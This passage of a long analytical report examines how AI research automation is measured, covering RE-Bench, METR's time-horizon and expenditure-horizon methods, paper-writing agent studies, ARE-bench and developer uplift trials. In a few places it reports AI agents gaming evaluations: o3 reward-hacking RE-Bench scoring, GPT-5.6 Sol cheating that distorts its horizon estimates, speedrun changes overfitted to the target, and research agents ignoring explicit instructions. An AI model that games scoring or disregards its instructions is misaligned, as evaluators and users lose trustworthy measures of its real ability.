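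Counting the agents' best attempt is reasonable because a company can run many copies of an agent, and sixteen half-hour attempts take no more machine time than one eight-hour attempt. If a program can identify the best result, the company can discard the other fifteen. But much of AI research has no such program. A team with sixteen proposals for a new training method can't tell which is best without testing them, and the tests may take weeks. Best-of-*k* therefore gives a fair idea of what agents can do only when results are easy to check, and otherwise overstates their ability.

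### Results in 2024

Wijk and colleagues tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, both released in 2024. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

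Agents led early because they could write and test new solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and they did so at much lower cost. An expert may spend a good part of the first two hours learning how the code works, but the experts then gained more from each additional hour. In Optimize a Kernel, however, the two models found solutions that differed from each other and beat those of all nine experts.

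The 32-hour result is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts, so the gain over a single attempt reflects differences between experts as well as how hard the task was. Eight hours is short for a research project, and RE-Bench contains no direct evidence of how much further one expert would get by continuing to work on the same problem.

### How later models score

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to judge whether its models are close to automating AI research. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it runs five of the seven environments and leaves out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks, which need internet access. Its models get 32 hours per environment, split into sixteen two-hour attempts. To reduce the role of luck, the company runs 24 attempts, repeatedly draws samples of sixteen, and records the highest score in each sample. For the Scaling Law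 Experiment it uses the average, because an agent that can't see its scores can't choose its best attempt.

By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models therefore did better on average than the reference solutions, which only 24 per cent of the experts' attempts had matched or beaten. But each of those attempts lasted eight hours, while the models had 32 hours, which is equivalent to taking the best of four experts. If each expert independently had a 24 per cent chance of reaching the reference solution, at least one of the four would do so about two-thirds of the time. A score slightly above 1 is strong, but it doesn't prove that a model is ahead of people who have the same total time.

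Google DeepMind concluded that both models were still below its alert threshold for AI research. The threshold is meant to give warning before a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This is the strongest use of the benchmark, but it depends on scores staying low. Once a model beats the reference solutions on average, most of the reassurance has to come from the difference between five short tasks and a team's real work, which RE-Bench can't measure.

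A second source of later scores is Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a data set compiled from METR's published records of its time-horizon tests. It counts each attempt as a success or a failure and does not account for best-of-*k*. On this measure, o1-preview succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9 per cent, OpenAI's o3 in 19 per cent, GPT-5 in 38 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 62 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, succeeded in 97 per cent.

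The lab doesn't give the score that an attempt needed to count as a success, so 97 per cent doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 beat experts 97 per cent of the time. The success rates also don't follow the order in which companies released their models. GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out at about the same time as Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts, less than the older GPT-5. With just seven environments, differences in scaffolds or a consistent failure on two or three tasks could greatly change a model's rate. However, the overall rise is much too big for such problems to explain.

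Attempts to cheat make high scores harder to trust. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3 gamed the scoring more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks, while human experts almost never did so. METR excludes the successful cheating it finds but acknowledges that it may miss some.

Low scores can also mislead if the tester stopped the agents too early. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a blog post co-written by RE-Bench co-author Joel Becker, argues that this happens often. It cites RE-Bench as a case in which a straight line predicted the benefit of more computation better than people who knew the tasks well did. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the agents lack ability, unless the tester let them work until further attempts stopped helping.

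RE-Bench therefore no longer shows the clear lead that experts had over the best agents in 2024 when given enough hours. Claude Opus 4.6 now passes almost every attempt in METR's records. Most other models still fail more often than they succeed, but RE-Bench has little room left to measure anything stronger than Opus 4.6. It is less certain whether Opus 4.6 would also beat the best of four experts in every environment. The clear human lead disappeared about as fast as METR might have expected. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon method, METR (2026) explained that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years. It has since turned to harder tasks.

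### What the tasks leave out

The main strength of RE-Bench is that human experts attempted the same tasks as the AI models, under the same conditions. Developers of AI benchmarks often compare models only with each other or with a fixed answer key. Without the human attempts, a reader couldn't tell whether making a script three times as fast was routine or exceptional.

The tasks are still easier than real research in several ways, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the main ones. The goals are clear, feedback comes quickly, and the projects are small. An engineer at an AI company may work in a codebase that hundreds of people have written, where a faster script is useless if it breaks someone else's experiment. That engineer also has no single number to improve. Of the parts of research described earlier, RE-Bench mainly tests writing code, designing experiments and using computing power.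 It doesn't test whether agents can decide which problem is worth a month of a team's time.

Quick feedback also helps agents more than it helps people. An agent that can test ten ideas while an expert tests one has a large advantage if each test takes a minute. But when a test takes two days on a thousand chips, the agent's speed hardly matters, and the outcome depends on how good its guesses are. RE-Bench provides little evidence about experiments that slow and large.

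The experts, like the participants in METR's time-horizon tests, were new to the problem. This makes the comparison fair to the agents, which also start without experience of the project. But RE-Bench doesn't measure how agents compare with people who already know the project, which a company would need to know if it wanted to replace its staff.

Seven tasks are also a small sample of AI research. If a model's score rises from 1 to 2 on one task and stays the same on the other six, its average rises by 0.14. With Google's five tasks, the average rises by 0.2, which is nearly the whole gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. More attempts at each task make its score more precise, but they don't measure how the model would do on a new one.

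Two further problems have grown with time. First, METR published the environments, the experts' data and the agents' attempts, which lets others check its work but could also put solutions into the training data of later models. Second, the companies train heavily on automatically scored tasks, as described earlier. METR notes that a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than those the companies train on to avoid overstating ability, which is hard to achieve.

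In some ways, the design may also understate what agents can do, because it gives them the same hours as people even though they cost much less. If an agent costs a tenth as much per hour as an expert, for example, a company could give it ten times as long for the same money. Better scaffolds might also raise an existing model's scores. Still, the tidiness of the tasks seems the more serious problem, because most research is untidy and extra attempts don't help much when nobody can easily tell which one succeeded.

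### Criticism of METR's human baselines

Comparing models with people also depends on how well METR measured the people. Nathan Witkin sharply criticized those measurements in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer about METR's time-horizon graph rather than RE-Bench. The original graph used 170 tasks, 97 from HCAST and only seven from RE-Bench, so the human times on HCAST tasks largely determine a model's time horizon.

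Witkin considers those times unreliable partly because so few people supplied them. METR had 286 successful human attempts for the 97 tasks, or about three per task, and some people worked on several tasks. If three people took two, four and nine hours on a task, their geometric mean would be about four hours and ten minutes, but without the slowest person it would be less than three hours.

He also objects that METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and that times from a small, socially connected group can't represent software engineers in general, let alone all people. He is right, but to study AI research, METR only needs people comparable to the researchers whom AI might replace. The more relevant worry is that METR's participants may be slower than those researchers. METR itself notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster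 than its participants. Measured against those engineers, AI's time horizons would be shorter than the ones METR published.

Witkin's third complaint is about pay. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, so someone who took longer earned more. It also paid anyone who completed the task a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all participants spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

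For example, a hypothetical participant earns $80 an hour on a task that takes five hours on average, and she could finish it in four. If she does, she receives $520 ($320 in hourly pay and $200 for success), or $920 if she is the fastest and wins the $400 speed bonus. If she stretches the work to eight hours, she receives $840 ($640 in hourly pay and $200 for success) but probably loses the speed bonus. She therefore has a reason to work slowly if she doubts that she will be the fastest. That reason disappears if METR has more work for her, because even without the speed bonus she earns $130 an hour by finishing in four hours and only $105 an hour by taking eight.

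The pay scheme therefore gave people less reason to work slowly than hourly wages alone would have. It could still have lengthened some of the times, but it's unknown by how much. To find out, METR or someone else would have to repeat the tasks with different people and a different pay scheme, as one reader suggested to Witkin.

### METR's reply

METR has answered criticisms of this type without naming Witkin. It concedes that its estimates of individual horizons are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5 it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It also accepts that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. For instance, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25 per cent.

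METR left failed attempts out of the human times because participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The independent check on LessWrong found that this choice shortens the models' horizons, which makes AI look weaker.

METR's main defence is that it cares most about the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's true horizon would be half the published one. The line on the graph would move down but keep its slope. AI would then reach any given horizon one doubling later than forecast, or six to seven months later on METR's long-run estimate.

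An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem. METR answers that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If the time estimates were right for the shortest tasks and twice as long as they should be for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range would be about 12 doublings. The real doubling time would then be only about 8 per cent longer than the measured one. This answer is convincing for the trend over many years.

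It is less convincing for the recent trend. METR mentions its economist Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the longer tasks have estimated human times instead of measured ones. If the same twofold error fell entirely within the last three measured doublings, models would really have gained only two, and the true doubling time would be 50 per cent longer than the measured one. The evidence that progress has sped up since 2024 is therefore weaker than the evidence for rapid progress since 2019.

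Direct comparisons with people are even more fragile. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, uses METR's data to estimate the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 and human participants would do equally well. METR's existing baselines give the figure in the title, which the post warns against taking literally. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate falls to 35.9 minutes. According to the post, METR has acknowledged that its participants were not especially well motivated. A twofold error in the human data hardly affects the long-run trend, but in this comparison it determines whether the model appears to have caught up with people or to be far behind.

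Witkin went further in replies to readers on Transformer, arguing that the graph should not change anyone's beliefs at all because it is too noisy to show how fast AI is improving at software work. He also rejected similar trends on other benchmarks as support, since many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and AI companies train their models to do well on them. His conclusion seems too strong for the long-run trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and none of the errors he identifies in the human times is nearly large enough to produce that growth. His criticism is much more damaging to claims that a particular model now equals a human expert.

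RE-Bench's comparison is open to the same kind of criticism, but its human data are better than those Witkin criticised, with about ten attempts per environment instead of three. Each expert had a fixed eight hours, so nobody could lengthen a measured time by working slowly, and participants had a financial incentive to score well. Recruitment remains a weakness because METR again drew partly on its own contacts, and outstanding engineers from AI companies might have set a higher standard than the 61 people who took part.

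## Longer and less checkable research tasks

By early 2026, METR's time-horizon tests had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

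To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 75 per cent of 16-hour tasks and METR has no tasks longer than that. The formula given earlier then puts the model's 50 per cent horizon at 48 hours if *β* is 1, but at 144 hours if *β* is 0.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up.

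Cheating also makes time horizons hard to estimate. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the success rate on that task, while counting it as a success can push the estimated horizon far beyond the longest task in the set. Neither choice is clearly right, because a cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly.

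Longer tasks would make the estimates more precise, but they could still differ from real work. METR listed several differences in its original time-horizon paper, which Witkin quotes. A program scores every task, which limits the form solutions can take and reduces the need for value judgements. No task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource. Lee adds that goals in real workplaces may change as people work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

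### Measuring agents in dollars

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The definition assumes that agents do well early and then fall behind, as they did on RE-Bench in 2024.

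If an agent gains *A*(*x*) per cent from *x* dollars, and people need *c* dollars for each 1 per cent, the horizon is the budget *x* at which

*A*(*x*) = *x*/*c*

For the agent, *x* includes the cost of both the model and its experiments, so an agent that runs hundreds of experiments where a person would run ten has a higher *x*. The measure also uses the size of each improvement, whereas a time horizon uses only success or failure.

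METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed level of prediction error on eight H100 chips, but they can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. These training runs are far smaller than those at AI companies, but some methods from the contest have spread. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, was invented for the speedrun and is now widely used.

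### What 1 per cent costs a person

Contestants don't record their hours, so METR had to estimate how long their work took. It interviewed two of the most active contestants, who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, and asked about six records in detail. Those six took them about 142 hours and improved speed by 9.8 per cent in total, or 14 or 15 hours for each 1 per cent.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the effort. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent. But on the six records where METR could compare, the contestants had reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated. Adjusting for that raises the average to about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

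The total cost gives a similar figure. METR estimates that the records took about 1,650 hours in total, or $250,000. Roughly the first $50,000 went on early records that mostly used known techniques. The later records, which cost the remaining $200,000 or so, cut the training time by 57 per cent. That is equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent, at about $2,400 each.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the total also relies on the model's corrected estimates. The interviews missed some work too. One contestant estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, apart from his work on any particular record. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contestants reported for the six records. The work needed for 1 per cent could easily be twice METR's figure, even without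 counting the published research that some records built on.

### How far the agents got

METR then ran six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to $10,000 and five days, and had 32 chips for experiments. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost.

The agents recorded more progress than they made. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to improve even if none of the changes works. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, giving them horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

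Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest final gain, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. METR equates gains of this size to one or two human contributions. At METR's rate, a 1.5 per cent gain by a person would have cost about $3,750.

The horizons depend strongly on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
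| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the agent's gain at that point. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.16 per cent after spending $160, 0.92 per cent after $2,300, and 0.94 per cent after $9,400, so it made nearly all its progress in the first quarter of its spending. This result is more reliable than any of the horizons because it doesn't depend on the human cost.

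Running the agent again from the start might not help either. METR explains this with a model that compares improvements to apples on a tree. Agents can reach only the low apples, which stand for certain kinds of improvement. They pick these faster and more cheaply than people do, but then there are none left for a second agent to pick. Record 78 already included some AI-made improvements, so the agents in METR's test may have found fewer low apples than they would have if they had started from purely human work.

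METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He would have accepted seven, but these provided only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others because they were too closely fitted to the exact target. One of these froze part of the model when its error was within 0.001 of the goal. He called GPT-5.5's new way of loading the training data the "coolest one", but said most of the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models.

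METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected the speedrun so far. That seems right for the models it tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The test also provides little evidence about people and agents working together. A person might have stopped GPT-5.5 after its first $2,300 of spending and pointed it towards a different kind of improvement.

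The interviews also give some evidence on whether a shortage of chips would limit automated research. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had plenty of computing power but still spent much of their time adjusting settings. At this small scale, a shortage of good ideas seems to have limited them more than a shortage of chips.

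If agents stop falling behind people as budgets grow, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR thinks that if this happened across all of AI research, it would meet many existing definitions of automated AI research.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A speedrun can reward a good idea, but it can't test whether an agent knows which problem to work on or whether an argument is sound. METR moved towards testing these abilities later in the year. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had five tasks, including a speedrun on a budget and rating conceptual arguments. The capability update by Kinniment and colleagues followed on 20 November.

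Most of the human completion times in the update are estimates, and measuring them directly would be expensive. METR paid earlier participants $50 to $100 an hour, so a single attempt at a month-long task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 at the same rates. Having three people attempt each of fifty such tasks would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, excluding bonuses and assuming everyone finished.

The speedrun study gives some idea of how wrong such estimates can be, although it covered different tasks. One contestant spent 40 hours on a record that Opus 4.6 estimated at about 7 hours, because he spent most of his time on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. If METR's estimates for long tasks were too low by the study's average factor of 1.58, the models' true horizons would be longer than the published ones. But errors that vary from task to task also make it harder to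 tell easy tasks from hard ones, and applying the same correction to every estimate can't fix that.

According to Newsroom America, the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

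Both tasks are relevant to AI research. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a result could mislead, much as a researcher does when designing an experiment. An agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would struggle to choose between two explanations of a surprising result. Judging philosophical arguments is a less direct test, since a model could be poor at philosophy and still interpret training runs well.

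The result for designing evaluations is also hard to compare over time, because a model whose designs improve from hopeless to nearly useful still scores zero. Small samples add to the problem. Even if a quarter of an agent's designs were useful on average, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that a sample of ten included no useful ones. The finding is good evidence that models can't yet do this work reliably, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon they will.

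Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He had already reached a similar result.

### Papers that their rival authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write their own papers without seeing the originals. Because the findings were not yet public, the agents couldn't look them up or recall them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

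Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. They scored originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. They mainly complained that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

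The two agents began well, proposing research directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small data sets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward.

Lack of resources doesn't explain the failure. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 and finished with hours left, even though they could see their remaining budget and their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored explicit rules on paper length and how much time to spend exploring, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements.

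The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. Although the models could recognise a weak paper, they couldn't work out how to make it strong, and they mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of running better experiments.

To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the software OpenAI built for its own models. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

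Unlike RE-Bench, the study has the weakness that no people attempted the questions under the same conditions as the agents. The original authors had worked on the questions for months, and a capable researcher who was new to the subject and had six days might also have written a paper they would reject. The rejections therefore don't show that the agents did worse than people would have in the same time. How the agents failed is more informative, because a person with half the budget left and a list of serious faults would probably have tried to fix them.

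These results are also consistent with agents' much better scores elsewhere, because an agent can be very good at improving a number and still be poor at judging whether that number answers the research question. Kirgis and colleagues list several reports of agents beating people when a program checks the results, including one by the company Prime Intellect on the NanoGPT speedrun itself.

### One step in an unfinished project

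However, companies don't have to hand over whole projects. A researcher may ask an agent only to repair a script or add a table. These tasks are much shorter, but the agent has to work with everything the researcher has already decided.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 75 tasks taken from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. Each task begins when the researcher made a particular request. The agent gets the project's files as they stood at that moment, an average of 41 per task, including old drafts and failed attempts. It also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average.

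A checklist determines whether the agent has succeeded. The 75 tasks have 1,173 yes-or-no items, averaging nearly 16 per task. The items describe what the researcher needed and leave the method open, so an agent can pass with a solution that differs from the original. Some items come from the researcher's later complaints, but only if a competent researcher could have worked out the requirement at the time of the request.

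The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed every item on 66.2 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9 per cent, and the other five models on less than 40 per cent each. Designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest stages for every model.

These figures look low partly because one missed item fails the whole task. If an agent had an independent 97.5 per cent chance of passing each of 16 items, it would pass all of them only about two-thirds of the time. The benchmark also excludes easy requests, so researchers would probably see a higher success rate in a normal day's work.

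But a single error can ruin an experiment. In one of the tasks, two runs repaired a broken training program, and in both cases training restarted and appeared to work. One run passed all 20 items and the other passed 16. The second run changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the reference paper. An automatic test that checked only whether training had resumed would have passed both runs.

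The earlier decisions and existing files seem to cause much of the difficulty. When Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice, three of the weaker models each passed about 69 per cent of tasks. When they added the requirements from earlier in the project, the same work passed on only 28 to 40 per cent. The drop partly reflects the scoring rule, because a longer checklist is harder to pass in full. Even so, the three models scored about the same on the shorter checklist but were up to 12 points apart on the full one.

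### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the work of OpenAI's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough way to put these figures on METR's scale is to take the middles of the two ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit METR's curve to the two success rates for each month. This gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is less than a fifth of the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 on its old set of tasks, and about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours that the leading models reached on the new set.

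Some of this gap probably comes from how the two organisations count human time. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates instead assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it puts at two hours might take a newcomer six. The gap would then shrink from eighteenfold to sixfold, which is still large.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run models for users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rates were 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis, but 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Coding can therefore be harder to automate than other parts of research, at least when the code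 has to work inside a large company system.

In his Substack essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about both present abilities and future growth. He points out that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

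He is right that the chart overstates what agents can do in real work. His claim about growth depends more on the choice of success rate. In the rough fit above, the 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend of six to seven months but slower than the roughly four months among recent models. The 80 per cent horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are only illustrative because they lie far below the shortest tasks used in the fit. Both trends can be real if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones.

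Reliability probably matters more if a company wants to run agents unsupervised. If an agent fails half the time and its mistakes are hard to spot, someone has to check everything it does. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. OpenAI is judging its own product here, but it has little reason to exaggerate the failures.

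### Human graders in place of programs

Human graders make it possible to test work that has no score. They can also correct existing scores, as when the speedrun's maintainer rejected changes that had accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's measured gain. Tests that need human judgement are also less likely to resemble the tasks companies train their models on.

But human graders often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A program that grades the same solution twice, by contrast, will usually give nearly the same score.

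Reviewers who don't know that an AI system wrote a paper can't be prejudiced against it for that reason, and a few AI-written papers have passed such reviews. In 2025, one of three papers from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But a developer can cheaply generate and submit many papers, then announce only the successes. Conference reviewers may also have only a few hours for each paper and may not be experts on its question.

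In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors knew the questions far better, but they also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One way to measure any resulting bias would be to have a second team of people answer the same question, then give the original authors the human and AI papers without saying which was which. This would also supply the missing human comparison, but the second team would have to do the research.

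The time experts need to review papers also limits these tests. The reviews took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Such slow reviews also make the best-of-*k* method used on RE-Bench impractical. If an expert has to spend two days on each paper, picking the best of sixteen takes 32 days, and it might be quicker for the expert to do the research.

AI graders could reduce this cost, but the evidence on them is mixed. They found many of the faults in the rejected papers before the human reviewers did, but in METR's November tests the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. A developer that relied on them could also train its agents to produce whatever other AI models score highly.

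A program can sometimes do the first round of sorting. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its speedrun solution, but the maintainer had to review only its five main changes because a program had already measured the speed. No program can do this for the design of an evaluation, so METR's researchers have to read the designs themselves.

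## Trials, surveys and forecasts of faster research

In the tests described so far, the agent works alone and people or programs grade the result. Researchers who use agents choose what to hand over, check the output and do the rest themselves. How much they gain depends on those choices as well as on the agent, so METR has also studied people.

### From success rates to time saved

Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour by hand, and an agent succeeds at it half the time. Writing the instructions and checking the result take her ten minutes, and if the agent fails, she does the task herself. On average she spends 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, so she works one and a half times as fast. If instructing and checking take 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes and the agent slows her down. A test of the agent alone would give a success rate of 50 per cent in both cases. In general, an agent with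 a success rate *p* saves time on a task of length *t* only if instructing and checking take less than *p* × *t*.

Work that passes an automatic test may also need repair. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, summarises a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source software projects. The study found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

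A solo test can also understate an agent's usefulness. An agent that does most of a task but leaves out the documentation fails the test, even though a person might finish its work in a few minutes. But a large gain on one kind of work may matter little to the whole job, so METR (2026) separated coding from other work when it estimated the uplift of Anthropic's researchers.

### The trial of early 2025

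METR's first large study of people was a randomised controlled trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but METR's method still matters.

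The 16 participants were experienced developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging more than 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

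The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive just by producing more code. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed changes, and found gains of 14 to 51 per cent. METR's developers also wrote 47 per cent more lines with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take, so the trial would have found a large gain if it had measured productivity by lines of code.

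The tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. METR also asked outside experts for predictions. The 34 economists expected AI to cut the time by 39 per cent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected a cut of 38 per cent.

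In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer. METR adjusted this figure to 19 per cent because the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI condition, judging by the developers' own predictions. The size of the adjustment shows that chance can have a large influence on a trial with 16 people.

### Why the developers felt faster

METR labelled the developers' activity in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

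Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI was unreliable. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that comes from years on a project. The evidence was unclear on whether inexperience with the tools contributed. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as the others, and speed did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

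The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could tell which tasks would be long, but misjudged how AI affected the length. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes by hand. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

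It's unclear how far the slowdown applied beyond these developers. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 per cent. It also estimated that, if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat could plausibly find anything from a 55 per cent decrease in time taken to a 193 per cent increase. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and thought AI could well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. Research at an AI company partly resembles such work, since researchers write many short experimental programs, but they must often fit these into a very large codebase.

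### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten people from the original trial took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
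|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

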